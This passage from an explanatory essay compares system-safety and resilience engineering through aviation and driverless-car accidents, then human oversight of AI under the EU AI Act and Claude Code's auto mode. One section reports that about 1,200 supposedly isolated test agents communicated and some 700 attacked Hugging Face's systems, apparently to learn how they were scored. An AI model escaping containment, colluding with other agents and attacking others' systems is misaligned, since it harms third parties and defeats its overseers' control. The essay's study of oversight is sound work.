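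The prediction had little support. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real sensor failure would also make the captain's control column shake, as it does before a stall, and bring up warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Boeing for not simulating the failure. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

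With the FAA's agreement, Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew did not know that MCAS existed, but they worked out that the stabiliser was moving by itself. They switched off its motor and adjusted it with the hand wheel as they flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned warnings about airspeed and altitude but not the shaking column or the procedure they had used. Mechanics worked on the problems in the log and returned the aircraft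 to service.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up while the first officer searched the handbook for the right checklist. The captain then handed over control, apparently without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

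Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the stabiliser's motor. In an internal analysis in December, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would now respond correctly within 10 seconds. It still estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

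On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew switched off the motor as the FAA had instructed. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

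The Lion Air crew who crashed knew they were in trouble but lacked the information to understand why. The Ethiopian crew, who also crashed, had been told about the fault and recognised it, but the prescribed remedy gave them no effective way to correct it at the speed they were flying.

Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, although consistent with industry guidelines, "turned out to be incorrect". They also faulted Lion Air's maintenance and how the crew worked together. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, concentrated on MCAS, and both the NTSB and the French investigators complained that it included too little about the crew, who had not reduced the engine power. The complaint seems reasonable, but it does not justify Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing needed to know what real crews would do while the column was shaking and several warnings were on,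 and forgetting about the engine power is one of the likelier mistakes in those conditions.

The flight from Bali is an equally difficult case for resilience engineers. The crew adapted skillfully and saved everyone on board, but they did not report the whole problem, so the next crew faced the same hazard. Tucker and Edmondson saw the same pattern among nurses, who worked around missing supplies without fully reporting the problem.

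### The arithmetic of relying on a pilot

An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on the estimate of pilots' performance. Suppose that a malfunction occurs once in every 100,000 flight hours and always causes an accident unless the crew respond correctly. The average number of flight hours between accidents is then:

hours between malfunctions ÷ probability that the crew miss the response

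| Crews that miss the response | Flight hours per accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 1 in 4 | 400,000 |

The equipment is identical in all three rows. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about one accident every 33 years if crews missed the response once in 1,000 times, and seven or eight a year if they missed it once in four.

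A manufacturer could not easily prove the best of these figures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one crew in 1,000 would miss the response, it would have to test about 3,000 crews without a single miss. But it could discover the worst figure very cheaply. If one crew in four missed the response, the chance that 20 crews would all get it right is only about 0.3 per cent:

0.75^20 ≈ 0.003

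A trial with 20 ordinary crews who did not know what was coming would therefore probably have shown if pilots were a terrible safeguard against MCAS, though it could not have shown that they were an excellent one. Investigators know of three crews that faced a false MCAS activation in service, and only one of them landed safely. Three crews are far too few for a reliable estimate, but two losses out of three would be almost impossible if the true miss rate were one in 1,000.

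The figures also support Bainbridge's point about practice. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years flies 24,000 hours in total. If a malfunction occurs once every 100,000 hours, about 79 per cent of such pilots would never meet it in their careers. Almost all of those who did would be responding to it for the first time outside a simulator.

The simple division also wrongly treats the malfunction and the pilot's response as separate. On the MAX, the failed sensor both triggered MCAS and produced false warnings that distracted the crew, so the pilots were least likely to respond well when their response was needed. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft battery case, the malfunction that filled the compartment with smoke likewise cut the power to the fans.

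FAA guidance has traditionally said that analysts can't feasibly calculate the probability of a crew error. If a failure is easy to recognise and the necessary action doesn't demand too much work or exceptional skill, analysts may assume that the crew will carry it out, which sets the probability of a missed response to zero in their calculations.

### Changes since the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to stay off if they disagreed. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA also required pilots to train for these failures in a simulator. These changes rely on both design and people, but design comes first, as in Leveson's ranking of hazard controls. A pilot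 is now much more likely to survive a faulty sensor without having to improvise.

In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce when they predict how pilots will respond. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing these predictions. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail.

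The same law barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners without a modern system for showing crews which alert matters most. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then, so Congress exempted them in December 2022. In return, Boeing must add a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10, the largest version, Boeing must also fit both to the MAX aircraft already in service.

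In September 2024, a broader FAA rule on safety assessments for airliners took effect. It applies common standards to flight controls and other systems, and sets stricter limits on hidden faults that could combine with one more failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA began work on it long before the MAX crashes. The rule requires the aircraft to give its crew information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act, which is close to Leveson's second condition. But it sets no limit on how often crews may fail to respond as expected, so the quality of predictions about crew response still depends on how carefully manufacturers test them and how hard the FAA questions those manufacturers.

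### Before an operator counts as a safeguard

Leveson wrote in 2020 that many designers and engineering standards assume operators can detect and fix failures in the equipment and software. She offered this as evidence that engineers do not regard people as machines. Boeing relied on the MAX's pilots in much the same way, but a system-safety engineer who took her three conditions seriously would not rely on this assumption alone.

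Such an engineer would check the conditions separately for each malfunction. For a false MCAS activation, ordinary airline pilots would have to recognise it in a simulator, with all the other warnings going off and without knowing what was being tested, and then show that they could move the stabiliser at any speed the aircraft might have reached. If a missed response could kill everyone on board, the engineer would also want the aircraft to survive one, with the pilot as an extra layer of protection. The airline would have to find out how real crews fared and tell the manufacturer. A full report of the flight from Bali would have shown Boeing, before anyone died, that its assumption was doubtful.

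Resilience engineers would probably support all of this but consider it too narrow, because it covers only malfunctions that someone has identified in advance, and nobody had identified the missile over Baghdad. They would also ask how often pilots fly by hand, whether they practise for problems they have not been told about, and whether they understand the automation well enough to predict it. The working group recommended several measures of this kind, including more opportunities for manual flying and guidance for malfunctions that have no procedure. Their purpose is what Woods calls graceful extensibility, the capacity to keep working when events go beyond the plan.

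The two schools differ most clearly over how to treat pilots' general resourcefulness. The 737 MAX shows why a system-safety engineer would not accept a weaker control for a known hazard on the grounds that pilots are resourceful. A resilience engineer would reply that airlines depend on this resourcefulness whether or not it appears in a safety assessment, and that managers may cut it to save money if they see no value recorded for it.

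Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot would test both arguments. BALPA opposes them because two pilots can solve problems together, and Leveson says that safety is the main reason the FAA has resisted them. A system-safety engineer could list the second pilot's jobs, such as checking the first pilot's entries and taking over if the first falls ill, and ask whether something else could do each job equally well. A resilience engineer would doubt that the list was complete. On the Lion Air flight that reached Jakarta safely, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit helped the crew work out what was wrong. The next morning, a crew of two had the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed. No safety assessment would have counted the third pilot as a hazard control, and no airline could justify carrying one on every short flight because of a single case.

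## Human oversight of AI systems

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system and being able to correct, override or stop it. Pilots do this with automation whose rules engineers wrote in advance. Many AI systems instead learn their behaviour from data, so their developers can't list every mistake that the person in charge may have to catch. Lawmakers and companies still rely on that person. Investigators had an early chance to study this job in detail after a fatal crash in 2018.

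### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

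Uber's engineers had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second at this point, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take control. By the end of that second the crash was unavoidable, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

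The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough. But Uber's driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Uber needed her to stay attentive through long uneventful periods, and the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at this.

Uber had also removed or neglected other protections. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

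The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because the NTSB had described how this kind of monitoring reduces vigilance. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

To a system-safety engineer, Uber made the same mistake as Boeing did with the 737 MAX by relying on a person to deal with a known hazard when it had a better control available. Uber's drivers had reported pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered such crossings. When British researchers recreated the Uber crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

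A resilience engineer would ask why nobody at Uber had found out how drivers spent their hours in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, which gave the company plenty to learn from. In one, a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, so the drivers provided some protection.

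Both engineers would have approved of Uber's repairs. The company turned Volvo's automatic braking back on and let its own software brake to make a crash less severe. It also put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away from the road for several seconds.

### How people supervise driverless cars now

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has no safety drivers in its passenger cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty, so the agents can't watch the road as the driver in Tempe was supposed to.

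The software in Waymo's robotaxis sends remote agents questions, such as whether to leave a blocked lane. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* quotes the company as saying that the software can use or reject the answers. Most agents can't drive the car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

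This arrangement avoids the weakness that the Tempe crash exposed, because nobody has to stay alert for a rare emergency and then react within seconds. But it works only if the software detects that it needs help. Uber's software was wrong about the woman with the bicycle for more than four seconds before it calculated that there was an emergency, and a car with a similar fault would not send the agents a question. The designers therefore have to make the car safe without the agents in any situation that develops quickly. That is close to what Leveson recommends, although a resilience engineer would value the agents' ability to handle unusual situations.

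Remote assistance agents can also introduce hazards. Ed Markey, a US senator, questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. His office reports that the companies tolerate different delays in the connection between agent and car. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff think an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Markey has since called for federal oversight of the agents, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In his report, he argues that a driverless car needs much stricter remote assistance than one with a person behind the wheel.

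### System safety applied to AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that developers can't make an AI system safe by improving the model alone. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to the people and institutions around the model as well. One of his examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

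Dobbe compares the Dutch case with four conditions that Leveson sets for any controller, human or automated. A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of it. The Dutch system used illegitimate inputs and had no information about what an accusation would do to a family. It also lacked safeguards, such as a proper way to contest the verdict. A more accurate algorithm would presumably have accused fewer innocent families, but the ones it still accused would have had no better way to contest the verdict.

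Dobbe also repeats three of Leveson's principles for sharing control between people and AI. Designers should provide more than one way to reach a safe state, so that a single error can't block them all. They should let people act in small steps, with time and feedback between them. They should make reversible errors visible before they cause unacceptable harm. The driver in Tempe couldn't act in small steps, because she had to take over the whole task at once after a long period of inactivity.

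Dobbe agrees with resilience engineers on much. He writes that operators usually have sensible reasons to depart from a procedure, and sometimes know from experience how to make a system safer than its designers could. He relies on Dekker for advice on how organisations can learn from errors without blaming people. But a resilience engineer would want to protect the operators' freedom to adapt, while Dobbe mostly wants designers to learn about the adaptations and update their own understanding of the system.

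*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar case against the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments. The paper welcomes the report's mention of system safety but contrasts the report's general understanding of safety with Leveson's.

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have published frameworks for managing risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. His analysis covered both the software and the staff, including the people who review the agent's work and the team that can shut it down, and considered how each might act too late or on false information.

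Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to the companies' existing tests. He demonstrates the method but doesn't compare it with others. The demonstration starts with 18 hazards that he assumes somebody has already identified, and follows only one in detail, so it can't show how many hazards the method would miss in a kind of system that is only a few years old. He also suggests that language models could do more of the analysis to save experts' time. The experts would then have the additional oversight task of checking the models' work.

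### Automation as a team member

Resilience engineers have long asked what automation must do for the people who work with it. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues argued that people coordinate well because each can predict what the others will do, redirect them and tell when they are struggling. They wanted software agents to meet the same standard by making their status and intentions obvious, letting people change their course, and helping people notice what matters without flooding them with messages.

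Current coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, partly meet this standard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes half a million sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

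A system-safety engineer would welcome an AI agent's questions to its user but would not count them as a hazard control, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on without asking, as a driverless car might. This engineer would want a check that works even when the agent does not recognize its own mistake, such as a limit on which files it can delete. A resilience engineer could accept the limit but would expect it to eventually block something the user needs to do, and would want the user to understand the agent well enough to know when to lift it.

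### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight is about to become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and policing. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

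- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

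These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

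Article 14 of the EU AI Act nearly matches the three conditions that Leveson takes from Rasmussen, since it requires that the overseer be able to notice a problem, understand it and act on it. The Act also puts safeguards in much the same order as she does. Under Article 9, developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then provide information and training. But the Act does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act or how many of the system's errors they must catch.

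### Green's objection and a reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Second, the policies therefore give officials false confidence in algorithms they should perhaps not use, and let officials and vendors escape responsibility when the algorithms do harm.

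Dobbe shares this worry, citing earlier work by Green and Amba Kak on how human oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful systems, while front-line staff take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. The driver in Tempe is an example.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

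A defender of Article 14 could reply that the law does not assume people are good at overseeing AI systems. It mentions automation bias and places the first duty on designers, who can make errors easier to see. Removing the overseer would also not improve the algorithm, and families it wrongly flags for fraud would still need someone with the authority to overrule it.

This is a good defence of having a person there, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence. An employer could give a recruiter training, a clear display and an override button, and still not know whether the recruiter noticed half of the software's bad recommendations or one in fifty. A system-safety engineer would agree with Green and want the recruiter tested before being counted as a hazard control. A resilience engineer would probably support the test but point out that it covers only the errors its designers thought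 of. The recruiter may be most useful when an applicant's history doesn't fit the form.

### Tests of people who check AI

The evidence since 2021 mostly supports Green's first point. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

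The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see an image with the advice, highlighting what the model had relied on. This explanation should have helped them spot the biased model, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement over advice without an explanation was small enough to be due to chance. The study used written cases rather than real patients. Even so, the clinicians did worse with bad advice than with none, although they were free to ignore it.

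Claude Code, a coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company built an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

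Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent when later given the same ones.

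| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a company had run a command only when both the tester and auto mode let it through, the two checks together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they were less likely to block the commands that auto mode missed than the ones it caught. They blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed, about 5 per cent. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16.

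Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because users who don't have to approve every step can give its agents longer tasks. The testers risked nothing of their own, and a developer whose customers' data was at stake might have read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and it is easy to build a checker that blocks too much. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

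The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so people may have used it for more dangerous work.

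### Whether experienced users grow careless

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This rate is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

By June 2026 nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing permission for such commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the permission requests or chosen not to be asked again. Anthropic's designers had in mind a developer who reads each request. Like the nurses with their spare barcodes, many developers had found a way to satisfy or avoid the control and get on with their work.

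In data Anthropic published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

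Resilience engineers would find this plausible, since they expect people to learn where their attention is most useful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that the same users did not intervene much more often. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help.

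Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The data are therefore consistent with users changing how they supervise, but they can't show whether the new method catches more dangerous actions than the old one. Answering this would require something like the swapped-command experiment, run on developers who supervise an agent in the way they prefer.

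What the software asks people to review also seems to matter. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more with one decision about the whole task than with the hundredth request to run a command. Leveson's advice to let people act in small steps seems to have a limit, because a long series of small steps can itself make an overseer inattentive.

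Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A system-safety engineer could welcome this design because it no longer depends on attention people don't have. But the user is still the backup, because the software goes back to asking for manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users will then be judging the most disputed actions after a long time without practice, the difficulty Bainbridge described in 1983.

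### When the agents outnumber their overseers

A developer can at least follow what a single coding agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents when they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

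Reviewing those messages and files at ten seconds each would take a person more than 190 hours. Nobody could have supervised the agents the way Claude Code's first users supervised theirs. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July.

Containment and monitoring had both failed, and a system-safety engineer would address containment first. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, and paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards. A resilience engineer would want those changes too, but would also study the nine days between the start of the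 attack and OpenAI's discovery of it, to learn what OpenAI's staff saw, what they took it to mean, and how easily somebody at Hugging Face could have reached them.

Requiring a safety case is one way to make a developer state such assumptions in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, and several researchers have proposed them for frontier AI. A developer whose argument relied on staff to notice a misbehaving agent would have to support that step with evidence, such as the share of planted incidents the staff caught and how long they took.

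Mylius argues that a safety case cannot give a high level of assurance without a systematic search for hazards. He also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that companies are unlikely to produce cases of that quality because the security they would need is so hard to achieve. Resilience engineers' reservation is that a safety case describes the staff and agents as they were when it was written. They would want it to cover incidents that nobody had planted or listed, by stating who is on duty, how many agents each person is responsible for, and what that person may switch off without asking anyone.

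## Whether either approach has been shown to reduce accidents

Developers must support a safety case with evidence, but Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. They make a similar criticism of STAMP, resilience engineering and most of their field, and say that researchers have no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. Provan's criticism includes his own side of the dispute, since he also co-wrote the proposal for guided adaptability.

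Leveson would disagree, at least about engineering. Her main evidence is the safety record of commercial aviation.

### Who gets the credit for aviation

Leveson (2026) writes that system safety engineering enabled aviation to reach extremely low accident rates. Nobody disputes that the rates are low. Holbrook reports 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, which is about 1.6 per million. In *Why flying is safer than ever*, Clearfield and Tilcsik (2018) describe a decades-long decline in accidents per departure and note that nobody died in a commercial passenger jet accident in 2017. One year without deaths proves little, however, and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within a year of the article.

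People disagree about what deserves credit for aviation's safety record. The Flight Safety Foundation credits Safety-I, an approach that Leveson says aviation never used. Clearfield and Tilcsik credit smart management and design rather than strict government policies, while Leveson considers regulation an important factor. BALPA emphasises what its pilots do. In 2020 Leveson wrote that aircraft design was only a small part of the explanation, and she also listed crew training, audits, pilots' associations and reports of near misses, all of which count as design in her broad sense of the word. But if training and reporting are part of the explanation, the record can't show that designed controls matter more than the skill of the people who use them.

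Ground proximity warning systems illustrate the difficulty. They sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, and American regulators began requiring them on airliners in the 1970s. The alarm prevents a crash only if the pilots pull up in time. Suppose that accidents of this kind happened at the following rates per million flights (the figures are invented):

| | Crews without training in the response | Crews with training |
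|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4 | 4 |
| Alarm | 3 | 1 |

The alarm alone prevents one accident per million flights, the training alone prevents none, and the two together prevent three. If every airline introduced both in the same year, the statistics would show only a fall from four accidents per million flights to one. Nobody could work out from them how much the alarm and the training had each contributed, and preventing two of the three accidents would have required both.

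Airliners had been getting safer for decades before Leveson and her colleagues first tried out the model now called STAMP in 2002. She says manufacturers had assumed that component failures cause accidents, which is the assumption she wants to replace. She also says some elements of Safety-III have been in use for 70 years, so her approach isn't entirely new. But aviation's record is much better evidence for analysing hazards and controlling them in several ways than for the particular method she now recommends.

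### Couplers on American railways

Leveson gives a clearer before-and-after case from the nineteenth century. American railway workers had to step between wagons to couple them, and many were killed or maimed. Managers blamed the workers and said management could only tell them to be more careful. In March 1893 Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers. According to a Scientific American article that Leveson quotes, the death rate had dropped by 35 per cent by June 1896, before the railways had finished fitting them.

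The figures need some care. Leveson attributes 16,000 deaths between 1888 and 1894 to coupling, but her total may include other accidents, because the article blames imperfect equipment for only "a large percentage" of the deaths it describes. A depression after 1893 also reduced railway traffic. Even so, the new couplers very probably saved many lives, because workers didn't have to stand between wagons to couple them.

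Medication errors fell on wards with barcode scanning, which is similar evidence but more carefully measured. In both cases, people introduced a control for a hazard they knew about. Resilience engineers accept that such controls work. They doubt that designers can list enough of the hazards, and neither case tests whether designers can.

### Results from STPA and CAST

Leveson cites more than 20 works on attempts to apply Safety-III in healthcare. She calls these attempts "very promising" and, two sentences later, calls the approach "promising and proven". Several of the works are theses or workshop presentations, and she gives no figures for harm before and after any of the attempts. She describes what investigators found after a nurse did not give a drug before surgery, but doesn't say whether the omissions stopped.

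Leveson sets a higher standard for medicines. She says that if a doctor prescribes a drug for an unapproved use and the patient recovers, this doesn't prove that the use is safe. Only carefully controlled studies can provide high assurance, although doctors need not always wait for them. By the same reasoning, hospitals could use STPA now because it has found real flaws elsewhere, but it would not count as proven to reduce harm. The comparisons of STPA with older methods are useful here, but they mostly counted hazards or requirements rather than injuries.

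She also cites a 2014 US government report that attributed significant improvements in healthcare safety to changes such as new payment incentives and better information sharing. The report supports her view that hospitals should change the whole system instead of making narrow fixes, but it doesn't show that anyone needed STPA to choose the changes.

### Results from resilience engineering

The evidence for resilience engineering is also thin. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a 2025 systematic review, examined practical Safety-II tools in healthcare. The reviewers screened 5,298 records and included 22 articles about 16 tools. Five of the tools had no empirical evaluation. Healthcare professionals generally welcomed the tools, but most studies measured whether the tools gave insight into work-as-done or how they affected staff wellbeing. Few studies measured patient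 outcomes.

A tool that helps nurses understand one another's work could well prevent harm, and better wellbeing is valuable in itself. But neither result shows that fewer patients got the wrong drug. Researchers can study errors more directly, as one study in Israel did when it examined whether the strategies staff used when handing over patients were related to the number and type of errors on the next shift.

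The best-known criticism of this lack of evidence is *The Emperor has no clothes*, by the safety consultant M. D. Cooper, published online in October 2020. Cooper argued that Safety-II and related approaches were untested propositions, and that no peer-reviewed study showed whether they reduced incidents or injuries. He was particularly worried that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had adopted them anyway. He was writing about workplace safety and called his article a position paper, not a systematic review.

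Cooper also claimed that resilience engineering is circular. He took it to mean working as close as possible to the point of failure, and argued that organisations doing this would have failures, add controls in response, and end up with the bureaucracy that resilience engineers complain about. His account describes guided adaptability poorly, because its proponents want managers to give up production when safety margins are thin.

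His complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because a hospital that adopts Safety-II to improve patient safety has good reason to ask whether patients are safer. Defenders of Safety-II could point out that researchers have now evaluated 11 of the 16 healthcare tools in some way. They could also say that Hollnagel wants to help organisations succeed in varying conditions, and that counting injuries would miss much of the benefit. But Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), who use Safety-II themselves, share the concern in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* that enthusiasm has outpaced rigorous evaluation. They add that the evidence for conventional measures in healthcare is "mixed at best".

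### How large a trial would have to be

Serious accidents are rare, which partly explains why researchers measure other things. If researchers randomly gave a new safety method to one of two equal groups, each group would need roughly this many cases:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accident rate without the method and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from two common statistical standards, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of finding one where none exists. The first two rows below use invented rates, and the last starts from the rate of 1.6 accidents per million departures given above.

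| What researchers count | Rate without the method | Rate with it | Cases in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 5 in 100 doses | 3.5 in 100 | about 3,000 doses |
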